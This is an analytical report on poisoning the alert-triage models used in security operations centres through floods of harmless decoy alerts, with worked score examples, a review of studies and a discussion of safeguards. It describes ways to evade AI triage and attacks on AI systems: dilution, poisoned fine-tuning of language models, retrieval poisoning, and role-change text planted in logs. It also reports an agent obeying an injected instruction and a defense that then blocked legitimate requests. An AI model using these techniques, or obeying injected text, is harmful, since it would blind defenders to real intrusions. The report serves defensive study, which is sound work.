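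Pooling closed alerts across thousands of companies makes a common category harder to poison, because each company contributes only a small share. If an attacker's 900 decoys at one company join 100,000 closures from elsewhere, the pooled true-positive rate hardly changes. In a rare category, though, one company's flood could make up most of the pool, and the lower rate would then count against the same alert at every company.

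If a flood aimed at one customer wears down analysts at a managed provider such as Sophos, they may also judge other customers' alerts less carefully, and the pooled tallies would include those decisions. AACT limits the damage somewhat because each customer's own figures influence its scores more than the pooled ones do. But for a new customer, or one that has never seen a category before, the pooled rate is the model's only record of past decisions about that category.

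## How far could a flood of closures lower the score of a real attack?

In a tool that relies on a single tally, a flood of closures could cut a score to a tenth of its value. Scores from a full model like AACT would probably fall less, but Sophos's researchers did not test it against a deliberate flood. To show the effect, the example below uses a simplified, fictional scorer with invented numbers.

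The scorer gives each new alert the recent investigation rate of its category:

score = alerts investigated ÷ alerts resolved, over the past 30 days

This is crude but realistic. Turcotte and colleagues used the same ratio, pooled across all customers, as the baseline that AACT had to beat.

### What 540 harmless alerts do

Suppose analysts at one company resolved 60 account-enumeration alerts over the past 30 days and investigated 24 of them, so the category scores 24/60, or 0.40. An intruder then sets off 540 more enumeration alerts without doing any damage, and analysts close them all as harmless. The score falls to 24/600, or 0.04. If a second intruder sets off the same rule the next morning, that alert also scores 0.04, because the score depends only on the category.

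The result depends on how analysts handle the 540 alerts.

| What analysts do with the 540 alerts | Investigated | Resolved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close all of them | 24 | 600 | 0.04 |
| Close 90 and leave the rest open | 24 | 150 | 0.16 |
| Leave all of them open | 24 | 60 | 0.40 |
| Investigate 216 and close the rest | 240 | 600 | 0.40 |
| Investigate all of them | 564 | 600 | 0.94 |

Open alerts do not count in the score, and AACT's rates also leave out alerts that analysts have not yet resolved. A flood can therefore lower the score only if analysts close its alerts. If the flood overwhelms a team so badly that nobody handles the alerts, a real attack may go unnoticed in the backlog, but the score stays at 0.40 until somebody clears it. With bulk closure, that can take a few clicks.

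If an analyst recognizes the flood as an intruder's work and investigates all of it, the attack backfires. The score rises to 0.94, and the next enumeration alert goes to the top of the queue. This needn't take much work, because one investigation can hold many alerts, and the average at Sophos was more than five. A very high score also has a drawback, since any further decoys would rank near the top too and could take analysts' time away from alerts in other categories.

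A flood also does the most damage to rules that seldom fire. In the example, the first 60 closures halve the score because they double the number of resolved alerts. If analysts had investigated 2,400 of 6,000 alerts, the category would also have scored 0.40, but closing 540 decoys would have lowered it only to 0.37.

Suppose the tool automatically closes every alert that scores below 0.10. The score falls below 0.10 just after analysts close the 180th decoy, and the tool then closes nearly all the remaining decoys itself. Turcotte and colleagues describe AACT's tallies as counts of analysts' actions. If the fictional tool counts the same way, its own closures don't affect the score, which stops falling at about 0.10.

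Real enumeration alerts would stop reaching analysts too, so nobody could investigate them and push the rate back up. AACT partly remedies this by sending analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise close, with an equal share from each category, so new decisions keep coming in even for categories it usually closes.

### How long the score stays low

AACT calculates its rates over windows of 1, 7 and 30 days, and a flood drops out of each window at a different time. Assume that the company normally gets two enumeration alerts a day, that analysts keep investigating 40 percent of those, and that they close the whole flood on the day it arrives.

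| Time | 1-day score | 7-day score | 30-day score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the flood | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| End of the flood day | Below 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 2 days later | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 8 days later | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 31 days later | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The 30-day score stays at 0.04 for a month, then jumps back when the flood leaves the window. If the 540 alerts had arrived evenly over 30 days, the score would have recovered gradually, to 0.06 ten days after the flood ended and 0.10 after twenty days.

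The table assumes that analysts' habits don't change. If closing 540 harmless alerts has taught them to investigate only one enumeration alert in ten, the 30-day score settles at 0.10 once the flood's closures drop out of the window, and it stays there for as long as the habit lasts.

A language-model agent may have no such schedule. REFINE, the research system that rewrites its agent's instructions from analysts' decisions, uses only decisions from the latest time window. Chen and colleagues discard older ones because a threat can become harmless, for example after the company blocks a malicious address. But REFINE rewrites the instructions only when a sampled check finds a wrongly closed alert or when the agent's accuracy drops significantly. If the analysts who do the checking have picked up the same habit of dismissing alerts, REFINE may detect neither, and bad instructions could last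 longer than a month.

A flood would do the most lasting damage if it led someone to change the detection rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers often add an exclusion to a noisy rule so that it ignores one harmless program or account. The study found that maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. It estimated that 86.7 percent of exclusions were still in force three years later.

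Exclusions were just as persistent in rules that were the collection's only coverage for an attack technique, so maintainers do not seem to review the riskiest ones first. These are public rules, and a SOC may manage its private exclusions better or worse. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also did not look for deliberate floods. Still, an alert with a score of 0.04 stays in the records, where someone could find it, while an excluded event never produces an alert.

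### Why a full model would move less

AACT also uses rates for each account and machine, the rarity of the alert and the stage of the attack, which a flood in one category changes much less. Suppose a real enumeration alert arrives a week after the flood, from a machine that played no part in it, and involves an account that analysts investigated the day before. AACT uses only the highest rate among an alert's accounts and machines, so hundreds of dismissed alerts about other machines cannot cancel out the account's high rate.

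Rarity would help too, because enumeration would be new for that machine even though it had become common across the company. The attack stage would not change, because AACT derives it only from the attack techniques listed in the alert. It records the stage as a number from 0 to 14, with higher numbers for later stages.

These inputs would help much less if the intruder launched the real attack from the machine that produced the decoys. That machine's own rate would have fallen along with the category's, and enumeration would no longer be new for it. Unless the alert also involved an account or machine with a more suspicious history, the attack stage would be almost the only input keeping the score up.

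One of REFINE's tests suggests that what an agent learns from closed alerts can be fairly specific to the programs those alerts came from. The test used alerts about possible theft of Windows credentials. A single rule raised nearly all of them, in both the period the agent learned from and the later test period. But 87.7 percent of the harmless alerts in the test period came from programs that had not appeared in the earlier one. The agent correctly dismissed 87.5 percent of the harmless alerts from familiar programs, but only 47.4 percent of those from new ones.

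Chen and colleagues considered this a failure because the agent escalated many harmless alerts. The result is mildly reassuring for a defender worried about floods, since dismissing one program's alerts did not make the agent equally ready to dismiss another's. However, Chen and colleagues tested only 150 alerts, assumed that all alerts reflected genuine traffic, and left out attackers who craft alerts to exploit the agent's blind spots.

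AACT also counts each category's alerts for the day, so the flood itself could change the score. Whether a surge raises or lowers the score depends on whether surges in the training data were mostly malicious or harmless. Large spikes at Sophos were often errors, so the model may have learned that a sudden surge is usually harmless. Turcotte and colleagues do not report how the model responds to surges.

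The strongest influence on AACT's scores is the customer's own investigation rate for the category, which is also the input that a flood changes most. A flood would therefore probably lower the score of a real attack, but by less than the factor of ten in the simplified example. Turcotte and colleagues' results do not allow a more precise estimate.

### Why checking the labels finds nothing

Analysts were right to close each of the 540 decoys as harmless. An audit of label accuracy would therefore find no errors in those closures, even though the real attack's score had fallen from 0.40 to 0.04.

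MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion* lists label flipping, in which the labels themselves are wrong, and "biased sampling that suppresses rare-but-critical signatures". Dilution resembles biased sampling because it changes only the mix of examples.

The score also describes the past accurately, since analysts investigated only 4 percent of the month's enumeration alerts. But it is a poor estimate of the chance that the next alert matters, because one intruder caused 90 percent of those alerts. Analysts still found 24 alerts worth investigating, the same number as before the flood. If the SOC tracked that number as well as the ratio, it would see that ordinary enumeration alerts had not become any less serious.

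To reduce the harm from bad labels, Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts' decisions and to the record of any category where several analysts have reached the same verdict. Both could help against mislabelling, but neither would help against dilution. Experienced analysts would also close the decoys, and agreement among several analysts that the decoys were harmless would make the low score look more trustworthy.

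### Would an attacker go to the trouble?

Turcotte and colleagues consider AACT at low risk from sophisticated attackers who adapt to it, because such attackers would have to keep imitating activity that sets off harmless alerts and trick analysts into labeling it as harmless. The researchers think these attackers are much more likely to try to avoid setting off the detection tools, but concede that the model will fail if analysts are fooled.

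The second argument is stronger than the first. It is not hard for an attacker to imitate harmless activity by doing things that really are harmless, and dilution does not require tricking an analyst about the decoys. Turcotte and colleagues seem to have mislabelling in mind, and they give their assessment in a short discussion without an experiment. Ndichu and colleagues found that researchers have rarely tested alert-triage systems against adaptive attackers, and they warn that learning from closed alerts could create "attacker-controlled blind spots".

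The fullest case for the opposite view comes from a much weaker source, *False Positive Conditioning*, an undated post by Garet P. on a personal blog. The post separates general alert fatigue from "conditioning", in which analysts learn to dismiss one category of alert. An analyst who has seen 400 harmless alerts of one type has learned something true about them, which makes the habit hard to question. The habit can also spread when a new analyst asks about an alert and a colleague replies that it is always benign. Garet P. argues that if bad rules can cause conditioning by accident, an attacker can cause it on purpose.

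The post opens with an alert that raises 847 false alarms in 90 days, then fires for a real intrusion on day 91. The analyst closes it in four seconds. In the post's timeline, analysts spend 8 to 15 minutes on each alert in the first ten days, but only 4 to 8 seconds after a month. These figures are illustrative. Garet P. names no SOC or dataset behind them and cites red-team reports from two security companies without giving titles.

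The mechanism is still plausible. After three months on the job, the junior analysts in Kersten's study relied on memory for some familiar alerts. But they also examined alerts from real attacks more closely. Garet P.'s story of a four-second closure leaves this out.

Garet P. lists three things the attacker needs: knowledge of the SOC's rules, a way to set off one category of alert without setting off others, and weeks or months of patience. The first is the easiest, because many rules are public and vendors document their default ones. The others depend on the attacker's access and goals.

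#### Cost

The cost of decoys is unlikely to stop an attacker. Huang and Zhu set the cost of a real attack in their simulation at four cents and assumed that a feint costs less. Even at four cents each, 540 decoys would cost only $21.60. The four-cent figure is an assumption, but repeating a harmless action costs an intruder very little.

#### A foothold

An outsider can cause some alerts, for example by scanning a company's public servers, but account enumeration usually requires access to the network. Garet P. thinks one compromised low-value machine is enough. In Huang and Zhu's model, the attackers have already moved through the network and taken control of industrial systems before they launch their first feint.

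Either way, the attacker has already broken in. Each decoy alert normally identifies the machine or account that caused it, so if analysts trace the flood to its source, the attacker may lose their access as well as the benefit of the flood.

#### Exposure

Each additional decoy gives analysts another chance to ask who is causing the alerts. If each decoy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of prompting that question, the chance that at least one of 540 decoys does so is about 42 percent. At one in a hundred, it is over 99 percent. These rates are invented, and the calculation treats the alerts as independent. In practice, analysts may grow less curious with each repeat, or a sudden burst may make them suspicious at once. Software that merges the repeats into one alert would also defeat the flood.

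A slower approach is less conspicuous but changes the tally less. In one of Garet P.'s scenarios, an intruder makes the same harmless network connection once a day for six weeks, then uses the same kind of connection for an attack. In the simplified scorer, only the last 30 of those alerts would count, and they would lower the score modestly, from 0.40 to 24/90, or 0.27. Garet P. adds that such a regular pattern could expose the intruder, because it looks like a scheduled task missing from the company's inventory.

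A quick burst can change a tally within a day, but it is easy to notice and gives analysts little time to form a habit. A slow campaign gives them that time but barely changes the score.

#### Patience

Few criminals would wait months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median "dwell time", the period before someone discovers an intruder, was 14 days. Kutscher describes criminal groups as working for immediate impact. Groups that specialize in breaking in often hand their access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang, and the median time to that handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

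The median dwell time for espionage was much longer, at 122 days, which would leave time for a campaign lasting weeks. But Kutscher's account of how these groups stay hidden supports Turcotte and colleagues, because an intruder who can work where no alerts fire has little reason to create hundreds of them. Espionage groups often settle on routers, VPN devices and similar equipment that cannot run the usual detection software. In some cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on such equipment, access lasted nearly 400 days.

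Mandiant sees only the cases it investigates, and dwell time measures how long intruders went undiscovered, not how long they were willing to wait. The figures also don't record whether any of the intruders flooded a SOC. But they show that patient attackers have a quieter option than flooding, and that many attackers lack that patience.

An attacker can also choose an alert category that analysts already dismiss, as BISMUTH did with its coin miners. If ordinary noise has already lowered a rule's score to 0.04, the attacker doesn't need to flood it. Deliberate flooding makes sense mainly for an attacker who can't avoid triggering a rule that analysts still take seriously.

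Insiders may fit that description best. Kutscher also gives a median dwell time of 122 days for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. These workers have legitimate accounts and months of access, and may have to work on laptops that the employer monitors. Garet P. describes an insider who makes repeated large transfers to an approved cloud storage service for 60 days, so that analysts treat the alerts as normal before the real theft. The post cites no case of this. But the insider already has access and can explain the early transfers as work, so two of the strongest objections to deliberate conditioning are much weaker.

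## Have poisoned labels been shown to mislead security models?

Poisoned labels have misled security models in experiments, and spammers have used false votes against webmail filters since at least 2010. But in all these cases the attackers or researchers supplied the wrong labels themselves, or analysts made mistakes that nobody had provoked. No published study appears to have followed the whole chain from a flood of alerts (link 1) through bulk closure by tired analysts (link 2), stored labels (link 3) and a model that learns from them (link 4) to a real attack that the model scores too low (link 5).

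### Honest mistakes at Sophos

The closest evidence from a working SOC comes from Sophos, where AACT missed two security events after analysts had mislabelled alerts. These misses are evidence for links 3 to 5 but not for links 1 and 2, because no attacker was involved and Turcotte and colleagues do not say whether the analysts were overloaded.

After AACT's other wrong closures, another alert still exposed the event. The difference may be because an ordinary scoring error affects one alert, while a wrong label can lower the scores of similar alerts, including others from the same event. Or the two events may have set off very few alerts, and two cases are too few to tell.

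Sophos learned of both events from reports made afterwards, so the count excludes any that went unreported. Turcotte and colleagues do not describe the events or say how many wrong labels contributed to each.

Experts at Sophos accepted AACT's error rate partly because they expected human analysts to mislabel more alerts as the queue grew. Link 2 relies on the same assumption. The experts have experience of a large SOC, but Turcotte and colleagues give no measurements to support the assumption.

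### False votes on spam

Attackers have corrupted labels in webmail, where filters learn from the messages users mark as spam or not spam. In June 2010 Microsoft sued a group of spammers over what Scarrow (2010), in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, called one of the largest spam attacks ever on its Hotmail service. Microsoft (2010) alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand.

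According to Virus Bulletin (2010), a security publication, an associate of Boris Mizhen, the lead defendant, also used the false votes to defend the messages, arguing that they could not be spam because so many users had moved them out of their junk folders.

A year later, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied the practice at a large webmail provider and named it "vote gaming". Spammers used bots to control accounts they had broken into and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. From four months of votes, the researchers identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers had probably taken over, with a false-positive rate of 0.17 percent. They explained that the votes led filters to treat spam as legitimate, so the spammers' addresses could keep sending for longer.

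The 2017 and 2018 campaigns against Gmail that Bursztein described were the same kind of attack. Bursztein also saw people use false feedback for the opposite purpose, to get legitimate content penalized. In 2017, for example, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app.

The webmail cases bear on links 3 to 5. Links 1 and 2 played no part, because the spammers could vote themselves.

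### A language model that dismissed Alice's alerts

The closest experiment on language models is in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) imagined a security team that downloads a model for its high benchmark score, without knowing that somebody trained it to ignore one user.

The researchers wrote 1,000 artificial alerts about suspicious programs, 850 benign and 150 malicious, each with a user's name, a line of text and a label. They then added 100 malicious alerts from a user named Alice and labelled them all benign. Those 100 made up 9 percent of the enlarged dataset but 40 percent of its malicious alerts.

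Karlsen and Eilertsen fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on nine-tenths of the data. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. They also tested each model without fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on only the 1,000 correctly labelled alerts. They gave each version 100 new malicious alerts from Alice.

| Version of the model | Accuracy, Llama | Accuracy, Qwen | Alice's malicious alerts called benign, Llama | Alice's malicious alerts called benign, Qwen |
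|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on correct labels | 96% | 86% | 20% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned labels | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed all of Alice's alerts. A team that compared them only with the original models would have seen a large improvement in accuracy, and the imagined attacker relies on that improvement to get the model adopted.

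The poisoned models may have learned to ignore Alice's alerts, or they may have nearly stopped flagging alerts at all. Because 85 percent of the original alerts were benign, a model that called everything benign would score about 85 percent and dismiss all of Alice's alerts. Both poisoned models got the same score, close to 85 percent, although the clean versions had been ten points apart. Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how often the poisoned models caught malicious alerts from other users, so it is unclear which happened. Qwen dismissed 71 percent of Alice's malicious alerts even after training on correct labels, so poisoning can explain at most the other 29 points.

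The experiment tests links 4 and 5 but skips the first three, because the researchers wrote the labels themselves. Getting the same labels through a SOC would be much harder, because analysts would have to close 100 malicious alerts from one user without recognizing any of them. One example in the dataset names Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords. The junior analysts in Kersten's study gave extra attention to alerts from real attacks, so 100 such mistakes in a row seem unlikely. The experiment also doesn't test dilution.

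Karlsen and Eilertsen acknowledge that their alerts are far simpler than real ones, and they recommend repeating the test on real security logs.

### Poisoned case histories

A triage tool can also use old cases without retraining, by looking up similar ones for each new alert. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some of those cases are mislabeled.

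Their system classifies network flows, which are summaries of single connections between computers. It stores 2,000 labelled flows, 200 for each of ten classes (benign traffic and nine kinds of attack). For each new flow, it finds the five most similar stored flows and passes them to a language model, Mistral 7B, which chooses a class.

The researchers poisoned the store by copying attack records into it with the label "benign". The copies still resembled attacks in every other respect, so the search was likely to return them when a real attack came in. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, averaged over the ten classes. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses cases or raises false alarms.

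| Poisoned records added | As a share of the store | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.270 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.265 |
| 100 | 5% | 0.242 |
| 200 | 10% | 0.225 |
| 400 | 20% | 0.200 |
| 600 | 30% | 0.167 |

In a separate run, adding one or two poisoned records changed nothing. The model receives five records at a time, so the clean ones outweigh a single poisoned one. An attacker therefore needs many poisoned records against a store like this, and an alert flood could provide them.

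But a flood would add hundreds of harmless events with correct labels, whereas Apurba and colleagues added hundreds of real attacks with false ones. If the harmless events looked enough like a later attack, the search might return them and the model might call the attack benign. The study didn't test this. In the earlier example of 300 alerts closed in bulk, only one label was wrong, and the separate run suggests that one wrong record would have little effect.

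The system was also weak before anyone poisoned it. On the same test flows, the language model scored 0.270, while XGBoost, a standard classifier built from decision trees, scored 0.678. The result is therefore a poor guide to how much a good detector would lose. The score also counts confusion between different kinds of attack, so the drop after poisoning doesn't show how many attacks the system labeled harmless.

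Like the Alice experiment, this one tests links 4 and 5. It assumes that the attacker can write to the store, for example through an outside threat feed or a knowledge base shared by several SOCs. Apurba and colleagues consider the 30 percent case an extreme that a well-run SOC would normally prevent by checking where records come from and having people review them. Analysts' closures during a flood might pass the source check, since the SOC's own staff would have written them.

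### Detectors that learn from traffic

An anomaly detector needs no labels. It learns what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever differs, so anyone who can send traffic can influence what it learns. In Giovanni's anecdote about the Lawrence Livermore system, this happened by accident.

Researchers have deliberately poisoned the data that detectors learn from. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes work by Rubinstein and colleagues on detectors that use principal component analysis, which reduces traffic to a few broad patterns and flags what does not fit them. The poisoned data shifted the detectors' model of normal traffic. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai later studied similar attacks on neural networks that monitor industrial plants and keep learning while in use.

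These attacks resemble dilution more than the Alice experiment does, because nobody has to mislabel anything. But they lack links 2 and 3, since no analyst handles the traffic before it reaches the model.

Detectors that do learn from labels can be vulnerable to very small amounts of poisoned data. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted hidden triggers in models that classify network flows. Corrupting as little as 0.001 percent of the training data, or one record in 100,000, was enough, and the models still performed almost normally on clean data. Apurba and colleagues saw almost no effect from a thousand times that share, but the two attacks have different aims. A hidden trigger affects only traffic that contains it, while false records in a case history have to outweigh good ones. Spelter and colleagues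 also corrupted the training data directly, which an attacker could not do through an alert flood.

Poisoned data may also last longer in some detectors than in AACT's tallies, which drop a flood after 30 days. A detector that learns continually may keep a "replay buffer" of old examples that it reuses at every update. As *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) explains, a corrupted example in the buffer carries forward into later updates.

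### Agents that write their own rules

Researchers have also begun to test attacks that poison the rules a defense learns, rather than its labels. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied SED, a defense for AI agents that writes a new security rule whenever it classifies an agent's action as harmful. In a simulated Slack workspace, they hid one instruction in content that an agent read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel, and the agent did so. SED correctly classified this as harmful, but then wrote a rule so broad that it also blocked legitimate requests to add or invite people.

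The agent completed all 50 legitimate requests before the attack, but only 18 of 50 afterwards, and 26 of 50 in a second batch of runs. One poisoned episode was enough to cause the drop, and repeating it did not make the rule any broader. The harm therefore depended on how the software generalized from one event, whereas in a tally it depends on the number of events.

SED became too strict, the opposite of the effect of disposition poisoning, and still blocked all 60 attempts at the original attack. Noor and Jiang also tried five ways to make it less safe, including flooding its memory to hide a useful rule and giving its judge forged evidence, but all five failed. They cite a similar result for another defense, Membrane. Poisoning 20 percent of its memory raised successful attacks only from 2.1 to 2.5 percent, but raised wrongful refusals from 10.8 to 15.4 percent.

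This is only partly reassuring for a SOC. SED learns from events it classifies as harmful, so when it generalizes too far, it blocks too much. A triage agent that learns from dismissed alerts might also generalize too far and dismiss too much. REFINE could have this problem, but nobody appears to have tested it against an attacker.

Noor and Jiang also found that SED could poison itself without an attacker. Its judge, a language model, sometimes labelled legitimate behavior as harmful, and SED then wrote restrictive rules. The two events that AACT missed at Sophos had a similar cause, but there people had assigned the wrong labels.

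The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. Three other models the researchers tried, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, resisted it, so SED had nothing to learn from.

The benchmark *MemoryDojo* (2026) tests another way to poison an agent's memory. The attacker adds one piece of text to the result of a single tool call, and the agent then carries on with ordinary tasks. The attack does not involve analysts' decisions.

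### The missing end-to-end test

This gap in the evidence is part of a wider lack of realistic and adversarial testing. Of the 87 studies that Ndichu and colleagues analyzed most closely, only nine used real SOC alerts or a working deployment. The rest relied on public benchmarks, simulations or limited data. Few studies tested systems against deliberate attackers, and almost none did so for systems that rank alerts or that help analysts with language models. Ndichu and colleagues call for poisoning tests on representative filtering and ranking systems, and rate this work as high-risk, medium-term research.

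Their literature search ended in April 2026. The experiments by Apurba's group and by Noor and Jiang came out later, and neither used a SOC's closed alerts.

A lack of data makes such a test harder. To replay a flood realistically, researchers would need months of alerts with analysts' dispositions and a record of how the analysts reached them. Ndichu and colleagues found no public dataset with all of this. Microsoft's GUIDE has the dispositions but covers only two weeks and doesn't record the investigations.

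Some work covers only the start of the chain, before any model learns. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack on software that detects attempts to fool a text classifier. The attack makes this software raise false alarms while the classifier keeps working correctly, so that human moderators stop trusting the alarms. It is a modern version of the false-alarm tools of 2001. The false alarms correspond to link 1. The moderators' loss of trust would correspond to link 2, but it is a prediction, which the paper illustrates with examples from hate-speech moderation and spam filtering.

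Other researchers attack the triage model through the text it reads. Intruders control some of the text in security logs, such as the usernames they try, and can put instructions or excuses there. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o mini. Plain commands to ignore the evidence never worked when the model was classifying logs, but text that tried to change the model's role made it miss 68 percent of malicious logs when it had no special defenses. This attack doesn't require an alert flood, tired analysts or a model that learns from their labels, so an attacker facing a language-model agent may prefer it to disposition poisoning.

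The closest to a full test environment is the simulation in Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026). It imitates a large technology company with 200 staff, 343 managed devices and about 415,000 log events a day. Canale ran 26 types of attack through it and followed each from the first log event to the analyst's queue. The attackers tried to fool the triage model by writing cover stories into log fields, and did not poison closures.

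Canale's results show that a model can miss attacks without being poisoned. A language model that triaged the alerts removed 90 percent of the false positives, but also closed 31 to 44 percent of the attack cases. Canale also trained a small triage model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct verdicts. In all six runs, this made the model worse at handling types of attack it had not seen in training, and it closed 43 to 86 percent of those alerts, up from 36 percent. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples, used in place of reinforcement learning, cut the figure to 13 percent. A researcher who poisoned such a model would need a clean copy, trained in the same way, to know how many of the missed attacks were due to the poison.

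One of Canale's results comes close to dilution. During a 12-hour warm-up, software learned which detection rules fired on which accounts and machines during harmless activity, then suppressed those alerts, much as a SOC builds up exceptions. This tuning made the rules far less noisy, but their recall (the share of attacks they caught) fell by two-thirds on types of attack that Canale wrote afterwards. The exceptions came from activity that really was harmless, as they would in a flood. But Canale had also adjusted the rules with the earlier attacks in mind, which may explain part of the loss.

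A flood can also hide an attack when no model has learned from the flood, and testers could easily mistake this for poisoning. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) describes a replay of recorded activity through a system that could send analysts at most ten alerts in a given period. The system dropped both alerts that pointed to a real attack, even though four of its five models had agreed on them, because earlier alerts had already filled the queue. With a higher limit, the system sent both. On a second dataset, the system caught both attack campaigns with a limit of ten alerts but missed them with a limit of five.

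## Which safeguards keep a flood out of the training labels?

A flood can mislead a model only if all five links hold, so a SOC needs to break only one. Six safeguards could do that, though each has a drawback when nobody is attacking. No published study appears to have tested any of them against a deliberate flood, so the evidence comes from work on accidental noise and, in places, from arithmetic alone.

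### Counting a burst as one alert

Software that merges repeated alerts weakens link 1, the flood itself, because it adds one closure to the model's tally instead of hundreds. In the earlier example, analysts had investigated 24 of 60 enumeration alerts, for a score of 0.40, and 540 decoys then cut the score to 0.04. If the software merges all 540 decoys and counts them once, the score is 24/61, or 0.39.

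The benefit shrinks as the flood breaks up into more groups.

| Groups that the 540 decoys form | Resolved items | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 70 | 0.34 |
| 60 | 120 | 0.20 |
| 180 | 240 | 0.10 |
| 540 | 600 | 0.04 |

The simplest way to group alerts is by time. Landauer (2021), in *Extraction of Cyber Threat Intelligence from Raw Log Data*, put two alerts in the same group if less than a set interval separated them, then merged similar groups into a single summary. The method was tested on 57,766 alerts from four simulated web servers, each hit by a variation of the same multi-step attack. An interval of 0.01 seconds produced 2,417 groups, while 500 seconds produced one group per server, each containing the whole attack. At good settings, merging similar groups reduced their number by about 80 percent. Fewer than 5 percent of the pairs of groups from different attack steps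 ended up in the same summary.

This method fails under steady noise. Landauer scattered duplicate alerts through the data and used a five-second interval. The software recognized about 60 percent of the attack groups at low noise levels, but almost none once noise reached about ten alerts a minute. At that rate a noise alert arrives every six seconds on average, so unrelated alerts start to chain together into one group. The 540 decoys in the example, spread over an hour, would come to nine a minute.

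Landauer recommends adjusting the noisy detectors, or filtering out alert types known for false alarms before grouping, and suggests that the filters could be built from summaries people have labeled as false positives. In a deliberate flood, such filters would help the attacker, because people would label the decoys as false positives.

*AlertBERT* (Karner, Landauer and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to learn which alerts tend to occur together, and groups alerts by similarity as well as time. It beat purely time-based grouping on data with added noise and overlapping attacks. The prototype uses only an alert's type and the device it came from, so it could probably separate an intruder's enumeration alert from decoys on another machine, but not from decoys on the same one.

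Grouping alerts is a serious risk when one of them is real, because an analyst who closes a group of 541 as harmless also closes the real alert, perhaps without opening it. A summary can make the real alert harder to see. When Landauer's software merges similar groups, it leaves out any feature found in fewer than 10 percent of them. This works for describing a typical attack, but if 540 of the groups are decoys and one is an intruder's, the summary omits anything unusual about the intruder's group.

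Reading a few examples from the group before labeling all of it would not help much. Turcotte and colleagues compared AACT with DeepCase, a research tool that clusters sequences of alerts. Analysts using DeepCase read ten sequences from a cluster before labeling the whole cluster. If one sequence in 540 came from a real attack, ten random picks would include it less than 2 percent of the time.

DeepCase usefully leaves unfamiliar alerts unscored. In the comparison, these averaged 8,558 out of 127,152 alerts, and 6,389 of them came from attacks. A grouping tool would lose fewer real attacks if it sent alerts that fit no group to a person instead of forcing them into the nearest one.

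*Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) describes software that detects a flood with a "token bucket". Each alert uses up a token, new tokens arrive at a fixed rate, and an empty bucket means that alerts are coming too fast. The software then either drops the alerts or compresses them by storing only the fields that differ from one alert to the next. Compression suits a SOC better because it keeps all the details in less space, and a reviewer can search the list of differences for the odd alert among the repeats.

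Grouping also changes the score when there is no flood, because alerts worth investigating tend to arrive in clusters. At Sophos, the average investigation held more than five alerts. Suppose the example's 24 investigated alerts collapse into five groups, while the 36 dismissed ones stay separate. The score is then 5/41, or 0.12. A SOC that adopted grouping would have to reset its thresholds. Otherwise, a tool that closes everything below 0.10 would come close to closing real enumeration alerts on a normal day.

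### Marking closures that nobody examined

A separate disposition for alerts closed without examination would break link 3, the storing of closures as labels. Expel's closing reason for automatic closures and Splunk's "Undetermined" are partial precedents, but none of the dispositions compared earlier for six products is meant for alerts that a person closed in bulk.

The software records how many alerts each action closed and whether anyone opened them, so analysts would not have to report which ones they closed unexamined. Training could then leave out those closures, just as AACT's rates leave out alerts that analysts have not yet resolved. In the example, the score would stay at 0.40 no matter how many decoys the analysts closed in bulk.

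Most bulk closures are probably right, so excluding them from training discards useful labels. Suppose a bad update makes the enumeration rule fire 540 times on a harmless backup job. Analysts close the alerts in bulk, the model learns nothing, and the next 540 arrive near the top of the queue, adding to the workload that made analysts close alerts in bulk. Counting each bulk closure as one label is a compromise. The score would drop to 0.39 after one such closure and reach 0.25 after 36.

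The disposition also can't catch every careless closure. An analyst who opens each alert for four seconds has technically examined it.

A model should also not learn from its own closures, which matters for link 4. Turcotte and colleagues left AACT's closures out of its training data. Analysts had investigated 34 percent of the remaining alerts, but the share would have been 13 percent with AACT's closures included. By closing alerts, the model would have made them look more harmless in its training data.

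The same thing can happen to a single category. In the example, the score stopped falling at about 0.10 because the tool's automatic closures did not count. If they had counted, the score would have kept falling to 0.04 without any analyst handling an alert.

Leaving the tool's closures out of the training data doesn't remove all of its influence on the labels. Analysts at Sophos see AACT's score, and a low one may persuade a busy analyst to dismiss an alert. The closure then counts as a human decision, although it partly reflects the model's score. Hiding the score on some alerts would give cleaner labels, but analysts would take longer to judge those alerts.

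### Rechecking a sample

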